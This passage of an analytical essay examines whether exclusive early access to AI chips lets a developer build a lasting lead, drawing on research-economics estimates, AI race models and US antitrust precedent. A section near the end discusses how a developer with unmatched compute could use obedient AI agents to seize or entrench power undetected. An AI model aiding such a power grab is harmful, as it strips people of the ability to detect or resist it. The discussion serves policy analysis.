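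A clean test would vary either computing power or algorithms and hold the other fixed. To compare algorithms, an independent group could give several developers the same chips for the same number of weeks, keep them from using each other's models, and score the results on tasks none of them had seen. Repeating the test with two or three amounts of computing power would show whether one developer's advantage grows with scale. The test would not show how much computing power that developer had needed to find its methods.

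A large developer could measure how much extra computing power improves algorithms by assigning chips to its research teams at random. Suppose it has 20 similar teams and gives half of them four times as many chips for six months. It then trains a model with each team's best method, using the same amount of compute each time. If the methods from the well-supplied teams are twice as efficient, the extra chips doubled algorithmic efficiency. If there is no difference, talent or luck matters more. The teams would have to keep their results from each other for six months, which few companies would want.

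Outsiders have to look for accidents instead. The best would be a factory fault that delayed one developer's chips by half a year but not its rivals', because neither side's skill would have caused the difference in supply. The overheating Blackwell racks of early 2025 affected too many companies at once to allow such a comparison. Export controls affect only some developers, but smuggling, renting and distillation make it unclear how much those developers lost. The Colossus 1 rental moved a large, known amount of computing power from one frontier developer to another, but it was not an accident, and a developer that is falling behind has more reason to rent out its chips.

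## Whether a short lead grows or fades

A small lead in computing power fades if both developers keep buying the same number of chips, because the difference becomes a smaller share of their growing fleets. For the lead to last, the leader has to turn its extra chips into further advantages, such as better algorithms, AI systems that do research, or money for the next chips. Meanwhile, the rival can learn from the leader's papers, products and former employees.

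### More experiments

A developer with more chips can test more ideas. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* includes a simple rule in which research output is proportional to the computing power used for experiments, raised to the power of about two-thirds. Under this rule, a developer with 25% more computing power than its rival gets about 16% more research done. If algorithms improved in proportion to research output, the developer would make almost seven months of progress while its rival made six.

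That extra month is probably an overestimate. In the earlier example of two equal developers, the leader has a 25% advantage only at the end of the six-month window, so its average advantage is smaller. Research teams also duplicate one another's work, and ideas get harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the removal of duplicated text from training data as an example of an easy gain that developers have already used up. The leader has to find the next, harder improvement, while a follower can still adopt the ones the leader has found.

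### More AI researchers

New chips help most with inference, and AI agents that do research run on inference. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates how many of these agents one company could run. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of tests, models generated about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to a working day. Dividing OpenAI's daily capacity by that figure gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert researcher would need about as much compute to run as today's models.

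If new chips doubled a developer's inference capacity relative to its rival's, the developer could run twice as many of these agents. But the agents would also need chips for their experiments. OpenAI used half of its chips for research and training in 2025. If 20 million agents shared that half equally, each would get about one hour a day on a single H100. With so little computing time per agent, choosing the right experiments would matter more than having another million agents.

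*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models make that choice. Each model got eight research problems and up to 40 hours on one H100 per attempt. The model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI, the same in every test, wrote and ran the code. The researchers recruited 24 human experts and used their best attempt on each problem as the standard. The top model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less computing than the experts to reach the same score (95% range 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost.

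This figure has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, 25% more computing power for experiments helps about as much as a research model that is one month better. A rival with a slightly better research model could therefore erase a chip lead. However, the test used small problems with quick feedback, and the models' final scores, a different measure, have doubled only every 14.6 months. The trend may be much slower at frontier scale.

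### Revenue that buys the next chips

Anthropic's growth in 2026 shows how quickly a good product can pay for computing power. Its annualized revenue more than tripled in the first quarter and was approaching $45 billion by May, according to Epoch AI. Its spending on computing power reportedly doubled from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. Its yearly rent for SpaceX's Colossus sites alone could exceed what it spent on all its computing power in 2025.

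Anthropic could move this fast because SpaceX had a finished data center to rent out. Anthropic's new contracts with Amazon and Google will add capacity over several years. Its revenue also grew without exclusive access to any chip.

Exclusive access would have to bring in a lot of money to maintain a lead this way. In the two-developer example, the rival adds 12 million H100-equivalents in the year after the window, so the leader would have to add 15 million to stay 25% ahead. A company that would otherwise spend $50 billion on computing power, as OpenAI expected to in 2026, would need another $12.5 billion to buy 25% more.

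Cheaper inference wouldn't cover that. Suppose the company spends half its $50 billion on inference and moves a fifth of that work to chips that do 2.5 times as much per dollar. It would save $3 billion a year, or $1.5 billion over a six-month window. The rest would have to come from new customers, or from investors who expected the lead to continue.

### How rivals catch up

Falling prices limit how long a leader can profit from being first. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in math, science and games. The cost fell by an average of 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The decline was fastest just after a model first reached a score, at 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. One possible explanation is that a company can briefly charge extra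 for a new level of performance before competitors match it.

The cost falls 2.5-fold in a little over four months at the average rate, or in about two and a half months at the initial rate. A rival with older chips could therefore soon match the price that the leader's new chips allowed, although the leader's own costs would have fallen further by then. Tabarrok (2026) makes a similar point in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, noting that frontier models are also getting cheaper to run, so cheap open models threaten the leaders less than it may seem. Some of the fall may also come from companies selling at a loss, which a poorer rival couldn't do for long.

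Hardware also gets replaced quickly. Nvidia has introduced a major new rack about once a year, first the GB200, then the GB300 and then Vera Rubin, so six months of exclusive access covers about half the time until a better one arrives. By then, the leader may have filled its powered buildings, while the rival still has space and money for the next design.

Methods also spread to rivals. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel paid for a study of what improved the first stage of training between 2019 and 2026. Patel (2026) reports in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that better data mattered more than better model designs, and that the data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and generate it artificially. The study used public data sets, so any developer could have benefited from these improvements, but it can't show how much better the leading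 developers' private data is.

The leader could stop rivals from training on its best model's answers (distillation) by keeping that model for its own researchers, but it would then lose revenue it could spend on more chips. A developer that wants both benefits might use a model privately for a few months before selling it.

### Can researchers replace chips?

Whether a lead in chips grows depends heavily on how well research labor, human or AI, can make up for a shortage of computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power. If a developer minimizing its costs then uses 2% more computing power per researcher, the elasticity is 2. Above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, meaning either can largely replace the other. Below 1, they are complements, and at 0 a developer needs them in fixed proportions,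 like cars and drivers.

A standard formula shows what this means for AI research:

research output = (½ × computing power^ρ + ½ × labor^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (elasticity − 1) ÷ elasticity

The table holds computing power fixed and starts with an output of 1. (With an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of computing power times labor.)

| Research labor | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.83 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
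|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times as much | 2.0 | 6.0 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2.0 | 32 | No limit | No limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between AI researchers and chips for experiments is 0.5, even an infinite number of AI researchers can only double the pace of research, so chips for experiments are nearly all that matters. If it is 2, a developer with many good AI researchers can overcome a shortage of chips for experiments. The developer still needs chips to run those researchers, so the inference gains from a new generation of chips become more valuable.

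In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared each company's computing power per employee with its wages and the price of computing power, and got an elasticity of 2.58. When they also accounted for the growing size of frontier models, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

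The two versions differ in what researchers need. In the first, they need computing power, whose price fell a lot relative to wages. Developers spent a growing share of their research budgets on it, as they would if cheap chips could replace expensive people. In the second, researchers need experiments near the size of a frontier model. If the price of computing power halves while frontier models take four times as much of it, each experiment costs twice as much. In this version, developers spent a growing share of their budgets on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

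Neither estimate is reliable. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and the researchers had no direct data on computing power for experiments. They assumed it was always a third of the computing power for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used more computing power for experiments than for final training runs that year. The wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu admit that a changing ratio could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, just below 1, when they calculated the price of computing power differently.

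*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the findings inconclusive and suggests an inexpensive way to learn more. Researchers could ask managers at AI companies how much more progress they would make with twice as many staff, with twice as much computing power, and with both. If doubling both helped far more than the two separate gains combined, that would suggest that staff and computing power are complements.

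One reply from people who doubt the bottleneck is that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so progress in software could supply more of both inputs. This works if researchers need only computing power, but it fails if they need frontier-sized experiments, because a developer that also uses the better algorithms in its frontier model can run no more of those experiments than before.

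Another reply is that AI could provide better researchers as well as more of them. The formula treats 100 average researchers and a few brilliant ones as interchangeable, but the *TasteVal* results suggest that good judgment directly reduces the computing power an experiment needs.

Even if compute and research labor are complements, software progress may still have plenty of room to speed up. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that, at an elasticity of substitution of 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. The gap between two developers a few months apart could grow a lot before either reached that limit.

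The most serious remaining problem for AI agents doing research is that some algorithms show their value only in large runs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* counts this as a bottleneck missing from earlier analyses. An agent with an hour a day on one H100 would probably never have discovered how good the Transformer was. A developer with more chips could give at least a few of its agents much larger experiments, so this bottleneck helps the leader even though it slows everyone.

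### The case for fast compounding

If AI did most AI research, each improvement would help produce the next. A software intelligence explosion is progress that keeps accelerating this way even with a fixed number of chips and human researchers.

In Tadepalli's model, this requires two kinds of progress. AI has to become able to do a growing share of research tasks, or the remaining human work will slow the whole process. AI also has to need less computing power per task, because a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli calculates a return for each kind of progress. If the return is above 1, doubling the total research done so far more than doubles what that kind of progress contributes, which is more than enough to produce the next doubling.

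The best estimates of the returns are 3.45 for the share of tasks and only 1.07 for efficiency. When Tadepalli varied the inputs within plausible ranges, both returns were above 1 in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns that the 49% figure is not the probability of an explosion. The result depends mainly on how fast efficiency is improving, and published estimates of that rate vary widely.

The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. Ho and Whitfill calculate that including it cuts the returns about threefold, to below 1. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research output, AI labor feeds back through only the remaining third. Research's dependence on computing power therefore makes runaway progress less likely, even though it also makes extra chips valuable for experiments.

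In Tadepalli's model, doubling the number of chips that run AI researchers has the same effect as doubling efficiency once. A hardware lead can therefore advance the process but can't make it self-sustaining.

If progress accelerates, though, a lead of the same length represents much more progress. Patel expects AI that is good at AI research to make as much progress in one year as was made in the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6. A typical head start in chips gives a developer a capability lead of about half a month, which at six times today's pace would equal three months of today's progress.

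Patel argues that AI research is easy to check. A developer can measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how many open math problems it solves, or how fast it learns a new video game. One critic, Cindy Wu, replied that most of the work is turning vague goals into measures a model can't game. Patel thinks existing measures are good enough because real improvements tend to show up on many of them at once.

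Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more skeptical. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he described a software-only singularity as something like ten years of progress in six months, from a fixed pool of chips and data. He put the chance of this happening in the next three years at 10% to 20%, because he thinks the evidence is too weak to justify more confidence. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50%. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, while Erdil's median date is 2040.

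Even Erdil's figure is too high for a developer to ignore. At the speed he describes, a lead of half a month would equal ten months of progress at today's pace. But the current evidence doesn't show whether an explosion will happen, so a developer that paid for early chips mainly because it expected one would be making a risky bet.

### When spare supply runs out

Exclusive access hurts a rival less when the rival can buy or rent other chips. At the end of 2025, the five American developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's total. But if OpenAI and Anthropic's computing power kept growing a third faster than the world total, their combined share would rise from 20% to about 80% within five years. Epoch AI calls this illustration naive because it just extends recent growth, but it shows how quickly the spare supply could disappear.

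Suppose the two developers are equal and each plans to quadruple its fleet every year while the world's total triples. One year, an exclusivity deal blocks half of one developer's planned chip purchases, and that developer tries to replace them with chips that would have gone to companies other than its rival.

| Year in which the deal starts | Combined share of the two developers | Share of other companies' new chips that the excluded developer needs |
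|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 11% |
| In one year | 27% | 17% |
| In two years | 36% | 29% |
| In three years | 47% | 62% |
| In four years | 63% | Over 450% |

Today the excluded developer could probably find replacement chips if it paid enough. In three years it would have to outbid most of the other buyers in the world, and in four years there wouldn't be enough new chips to buy. It could still rent older chips from other companies, but it would need nearly all of them.

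Supply is already tighter than these shares suggest, because cloud companies have committed much of their capacity in long contracts. Factories can't easily make enough extra chips to compensate. Once the top developers use most of the world's chips, they could keep quadrupling their fleets only if worldwide spending on AI infrastructure, already close to $1 trillion a year, more than doubled every year. If OpenAI and Anthropic grow more slowly than in the illustration, the shortage will come later.

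### When six months would have lasting effects

A developer that got six months of exclusive access starting today would probably have little of its lead left after a year. The top developers still don't control most of the world's chips, and no one has shown that AI research can keep speeding itself up.

Contracts are the most likely way to make the lead last. If the leader used its early revenue to reserve several years of chips and power, it would keep that supply after its exclusive access ended, and its rivals would have less left to buy. This requires chips and power to be in short supply and the leader to earn enough new revenue to outspend companies that can raise billions of dollars themselves, but it doesn't require a breakthrough in automated research.

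For research to turn a short lead into a lasting one, AI would have to do most of the research during the window, and extra chips would have to speed that research up substantially. The leader would also have to keep its methods and best models private. If Kokotajlo is right about 2027, a window that year could be worth far more than one in 2026, but a developer signing a contract a year or more in advance can't know whether it has picked the right six months.

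Even then, a rival one month behind could reach the same acceleration a month later. It would stay behind for good only if the leader used that month to do something the rival couldn't undo, such as buying up the chips the rival needed.

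## How a hardware lead changes racing and safety

A developer that is a month ahead of its rivals could use the time to make its next model stronger, or to test the model and fix the problems it finds. The case for letting a careful developer lead depends on that developer using the time for testing. Economists and AI researchers have built several mathematical models of this choice, and the results differ on whether a wider lead makes the leader more careful.

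### A race between teams that can cut corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so:

score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score wins. If its safety level is 0.8, its AI has an 80% chance of working and a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 values a rival's success as much as its own, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers it as bad as a disaster.

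Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the follower can win only by going below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth slightly less than s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The leader can therefore raise its safety until the two are equal:

leader's safety = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

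If enmity is 0.5 and the gap is a narrow 0.1, the leader keeps a safety level of 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80%. If the leader tried 0.3, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.2, which would be worth more to the follower than the 0.15 it would get by losing. With a wide gap of 0.4, the leader keeps a safety level of 0.8, and the risk falls to 20%.

Exclusive chips could therefore make the race safer, but only if the right team gets them. Suppose the gap starts at 0.1 and a new chip adds 0.1 to a team's capability:

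| Who gets the new chip | Gap | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both teams or neither | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Only the leader | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Only the follower | 0 | 0 | 100% |

OpenAI has the clearest exclusivity clause of any developer, but its best public model was roughly level with Anthropic's in December 2026. The clause could widen or close any gap between the two companies, depending on which is actually ahead.

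### Why a small advantage could backfire

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) presents a later model that includes computing power directly. It assumes that developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety, and that a more capable AI can be harder to make safe. In this model, when one of two developers gets cheaper computing power, a disaster often becomes more likely at first. The risk falls only when the advantage is so large that the rival can hardly compete, because the favored developer can then be careful and still win.

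An example shows why the risk rises. Suppose performance and safety work each grow with the square root of the computing power used for them, and the odds of avoiding a disaster are proportional to safety work divided by performance to the power of 1.5. If a developer quadruples the computing power for both, its performance and safety work double, but its odds of avoiding a disaster fall by 29%. If the odds were 4 to 1 before, the risk of disaster rises from 20% to 26%. To prevent this, the developer would have to use a larger share of its new computing power for safety, which is hard while a rival is close.

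Six months of exclusive access to a typical new chip gives a developer at most about 25% more computing power than an otherwise equal rival. That is probably too little to put the rival out of the race, so the pessimistic half of this result seems more relevant. Jensen and colleagues also found that giving cheap computing power to a developer only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often makes the outcome less safe, so giving the chips to the more careful company is a less reliable way to improve safety than it sounds.

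Developers that fall behind may also take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a racing game in pairs. In each round, a player could choose Safe and move one step, or Unsafe and move one and a half. Unsafe also gave a larger immediate reward, but it raised the player's chance of a setback at the end. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was ahead lowered that player's odds of choosing Unsafe by roughly a quarter.

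The evidence on race position is weak. The effect was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis, and the researchers had not planned to test it. Players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves did not become more careful when they were ahead. The 338 players also risked only small payments, while AI developers could be risking their companies.

The leader may also use its advantage to go faster. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Both race if the danger is low, but if it is high enough, the leader may pause until safety knowledge or its rival catches up, while the follower keeps racing.

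A leader that pauses loses part of its lead. In one numerical example, a leader facing a rival that never slows down earns 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by slowing until the rival catches up. The difference is only 1.5%, but a firm that maximizes profit will race. Fudenberg and Koh also note that if the follower slows down, waiting for it becomes less attractive to the leader. A wider gap could therefore make the leader less willing to pause, the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found.

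The two models give different results because they make different assumptions about the value of a lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only winning matters, so a team gains nothing from being further ahead than it needs to be and can use the rest of its lead for safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm earns more for as long as it stays ahead. AI developers already sell their models and use the revenue to buy more chips, so the second assumption is closer to their situation.

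### What developers know about one another

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. In one case, two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2. If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, both take every precaution and the risk of disaster is zero. If each knows only its own capability, the risk is 33%. If each knows both, the risk is 42%, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

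Later work mostly supports openness. Jensen and colleagues cite 2022 research in which revealing capabilities reduces risk, except when rivalry is intense and cutting corners nearly guarantees a win. Fudenberg and Koh found that firms have more difficulty sustaining a joint slowdown when each can hide a new model before releasing it. A longer delay lets a firm that breaks the agreement build a larger secret lead.

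The main difference is whether developers can respond to each other. In Armstrong's model, teams choose their level of safety once, so information can only give them more reason to cut corners. When firms can change course, one firm can stop because it sees that the other has stopped. But *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that faster monitoring does not always help. Two firms that only partly trust each other may each wait for the other to stop first, and faster monitoring can make waiting more tempting.

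A lead improves safety only to the extent that the leader knows about it. Suppose the gap is 0.4 and the enmity is 0.5, but the leader thinks the gap is 0.1. It will keep a safety level of 0.2 when it could have kept 0.8, and the risk will be 80% instead of 20%. Such mistakes are easy to make with hardware because a developer knows how many new chips it has but may not know that its rival has rented a data center full of older ones.

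Too much confidence can also be dangerous. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries competing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). It suggests that the leading country may be more willing to race if it is sure how much capability superintelligence requires.

### Who bears the harm

The models also differ in who suffers when a developer neglects safety. In *To regulate or not* (2019), only that developer does, as when a faulty product ruins its maker's reputation. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster hurts everyone, but only the winner can cause one, so a careful leader that stays ahead keeps everyone safe.

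If any developer can cause a disaster, one careful leader isn't enough to prevent it. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) modeled three equal developers that share this danger. Each gets the full benefit of going faster but considers only a third of the danger it adds. When all three race, they use half of their computing power to make AI more capable, and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. If one of them almost stops this work, the others still use 35% of their computing power for it, and the risk falls to 57%. If a common rule makes all three slow down that much, the risk is 6%. One developer's restraint thus achieves only 27% of the risk reduction that the rule would.

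The 75% is an assumption from an AI Futures Project scenario, so the comparison between the cases is more useful than the individual figures. Gan also gives a reason to think that a short head start matters little commercially. In the model, a developer a year ahead of both its rivals has a 55% chance of winning the main prize, compared with 33% if all three are level. By the same formula, a two-month head start raises its chance only to 37%.

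### Time for safety or too much power

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the best-known advocate of leading to make AI safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for slower progress in capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argued that a leading company can also pull its competitors toward better practices. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies usually become more interested in the practice.

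Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that a company can set an example without leading, though less powerfully. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that setting an example from the lead isn't worth speeding up the field. He thinks Anthropic's racing encourages others to race toward superintelligence, and he considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate.

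A different objection is that a developer with unmatched computing power would be dangerous even if its AI worked perfectly. Anyone who wants to seize power illegally today needs the cooperation of many employees, officials and soldiers, who can refuse or warn others. AI agents could do much of these people's work without refusing. Parrack points out that a country with more computing power can run more AI workers in its economy and, if necessary, its military. The same would be true of a company within a country, and if no one else had comparable AI, others might be unable to detect or resist what it was doing.

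Supporters of a strong leader can reply that a close race doesn't keep power divided for long if the winner takes everything, and that it makes an accident more likely. In Gan's model, the risk is 53% with two racing developers and 75% with three. In *Racing to Ruin*, competing firms never stop earlier than a monopolist would. Outsiders could also watch a single leader closely. Amodei wants independent evaluators inside every frontier developer, with roughly the access of an employee.

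The best answer is that these models count only disasters. If a developer kept its AI under control and used it to dominate everyone else, Armstrong and colleagues' model would count this as a success for the winner and a loss for its rivals. Monitoring the leader also requires someone with the power to stop it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it.

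Both sides are mostly arguing about much longer leads than exclusive chips are likely to give. A typical six-month window of exclusive access puts a developer about half a month ahead in capability, which is too little time to carry out a large safety program or gain unchecked power. Cutting rivals off from all new chips, or automating AI research during the window, would increase both the time available for safety work and the risk of domination.

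### Would a lead cover a 60-to-90-day wait?

In his second essay, Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period between training a much more capable model and using it to improve future models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it substantially (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The aim is to keep AI from improving itself faster than people can follow. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

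A waiting developer can keep doing research with its previous model, so it loses less than the full 60 or 90 days. The loss depends on how much the new model would have sped up research:

| Research speed with the new model | Progress lost in a 60-day wait | Progress lost in a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 10 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 30 days | 45 days |

Exclusive chips typically give a developer a lead of two to three and a half months in *computing power*, which amounts to only about half a month to a month in capability. That would be long enough for one wait if the new model helped research only slightly. It might not be long enough if the model doubled the speed of research, and by the next wait the developer would probably have used up its lead. A lead of two or three months in capability would cover every case in the table.

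The losses add up because each new model triggers another wait. Lifland estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that 60-day waits would delay superintelligence by about four months, and 14-day waits by 37 days. Both sets of estimates use models from the AI Futures Project, so they aren't independent, and Lifland says the uncertainty is high.

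If the law applied to every American developer, none would need a lead over the others to comply, but the country would need a lead over foreign developers. China's best models were roughly three to ten months behind in late 2026, so a total delay of four or five months could use up half or all of that lead. Parrack thinks the United States can still slow down without losing its lead because it has nine times as much computing power. Lifland replies, in effect, that a few months aren't enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, which would probably require an agreement with China.

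### Whether exclusivity makes agreements easier

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, says each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Exclusive chips could relieve some of that pressure on the leader and give it something to trade. Jensen and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which a leader far enough ahead gains by sharing technology with a follower that agrees to leave the race. A developer with exclusive chips could similarly offer to share them with rivals that accept a limit on training, though competition law might restrict such a deal.

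But a temporary advantage is awkward to negotiate over, because each side has a reason to reject the rule the other prefers. Suppose the leader has 5 million H100-equivalents, its rival has 4 million, and the leader's exclusive access ends in a month. Freezing both fleets would end the rival's chance to catch up, while capping training runs at the same size would take away the advantage the leader paid for.

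Secrecy makes an agreement even harder. Developers can't easily check whether rivals are keeping a promise to slow down without knowing what hardware those rivals have or which model they use internally. Cerebras kept the names of the competitors in OpenAI's contract confidential. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder to cooperate on safety research.

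Exclusive access probably makes agreements harder to reach while it lasts. It might help if it put the leader so far ahead that the leader could offer generous terms, but no known chip contract gives a developer such a lead.

In September 2026, Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the industry's main agreement so far. It is a voluntary commitment to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that it doesn't limit developers' speed, so each gains as much as before from speeding up.

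### Have developers used a lead to slow down?

Anthropic provides a recent example, although it delayed training rather than a release. Amodei says the company postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident forced the delay, which Amodei called very substantial because American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart." Amodei also says Anthropic has paused model launches and has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead.

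Anthropic had the highest-ranked public model at the beginning of December, so its delay fits the idea that being ahead lets a developer be careful. But the company kept doing other research during those six weeks. Lifland estimates that the delay will push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic provided the evidence that safety was the main reason for the delay, less than two weeks after it sold shares to the public.

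The example is even weaker evidence about the effects of exclusive hardware, because Anthropic reached the front using chips rented from several suppliers, and some of its competitors could use the same kinds. No developer is known to have delayed a model because exclusive access to a chip gave it time to spare.

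## What competition law and governments can do

So far, vendors and developers have settled the terms of exclusive access between themselves. Competition law limits what they may agree to, but a lawsuit usually takes years and an exclusivity window may last only six months. Governments also create exclusive access when they decide which countries may buy a chip.

### American law on promises not to supply rivals

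Section 3 of the Clayton Act, the American statute written for exclusive contracts, doesn't apply well to a named-competitor clause. It covers sales made on the condition that the buyer won't use goods from the seller's competitors. Nvidia might violate it, for example, by selling GPUs to a developer only if the developer agreed not to use AMD's. A named-competitor clause restricts the seller instead. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Sale, etc., on agreement not to use goods of competitor* (2024), also refers only to goods such as machinery and supplies, while OpenAI's contract with Cerebras is for computing capacity, which a court might well call a service.

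The Sherman Act fits better. Section 1 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and section 2 bans gaining or keeping a monopoly by excluding rivals. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, can also act against "unfair methods of competition" under the FTC Act. A developer that loses out can also sue under the Sherman Act and, if it wins, collect three times its losses.

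These laws leave vendors a lot of freedom. American courts generally let a company choose its customers, so if Nvidia simply shipped its first racks to one developer, the others would have little basis for a lawsuit. The legal risk starts when the vendor promises that developer it won't supply the others, even though that promise may leave the others no worse off.

According to FTC guidance, exclusive contracts are generally lawful, but a monopolist can use them to keep newcomers from getting what they need to compete. Economists call this input foreclosure. The danger grows with the length of the contract and the share of suppliers it covers, and shrinks if rivals can buy elsewhere.

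The closest precedent comes from medicine. Vyera Pharmaceuticals sold Daraprim, a treatment for a rare parasitic infection, and raised its price from $17.50 to $750 a tablet. Only one company, Fukuzyu, had approval to make the active ingredient for the American market. The FTC's complaint alleged that Fukuzyu agreed to sell it for human use in the United States only to Vyera and its partners, who then moved to sideline a second potential supplier. *What the Antitrust Case Against Martin Shkreli Tells Us* (Brodsky and Stock, 2022) reports that Vyera also kept generic drug makers from getting the samples they needed for tests, which delayed their entry by at least 18 months. The court found Vyera's founder, Martin Shkreli, personally liable for $64.6 million, and the FTC later announced that an appeals court had upheld the ruling.

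Vyera had no competitor for the drug, and its supplier had no approved competitor for the ingredient. No AI developer is in that position. OpenAI has strong rivals, and they can buy other chips.

A buyer can face antitrust enforcement even without a monopoly. According to JD Supra's *Murky Waters*, the FTC required Pool Corporation, a large American distributor of swimming pool supplies, to change its agreements with manufacturers by removing terms that could have kept new distributors out. The case ended in a settlement, so no court tested the FTC's theory.

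### How much of a market a contract may close off

The standard test comes from *Tampa Electric Co. v. Nashville Coal Co.* (1961), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a coal contract. Tampa Electric, a Florida power company, had agreed to buy all the coal for a new plant from one supplier for 20 years. Shortly before the first delivery, the supplier backed out, arguing that the contract was illegal. Two lower courts agreed, because the plant would burn more coal than the rest of peninsular Florida. The Supreme Court reversed them.

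The U.S. Supreme Court set out three steps. A judge first identifies the type of product, then the area where the seller operates and the buyer can realistically turn for supplies, and finally asks whether the contract closes off a substantial share of that market. The Court rejected a proposal to count only Florida or its neighborhood. About 700 producers could have supplied Tampa Electric, and its contract came to roughly 1% of their output. The Court also said that a large dollar value ordinarily means little by itself, so the $20 billion in OpenAI's contract wouldn't be enough to show that it closes off a substantial share of the market.

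A chip maker that regretted giving up the rest of the market could also go to court itself and argue, as the coal supplier did, that its promise of exclusivity was never enforceable.

The Court never fixed a percentage for a "substantial share." The antitrust lawyer Rosch reads a 1984 ruling as protecting contracts that close off no more than 30% of the market, and thinks a short contract might be lawful even above that. Many courts look for 40% or 50%. But in the government's 2001 case against Microsoft, a federal appeals court said a monopolist's exclusive contracts could be illegal at a lower share.

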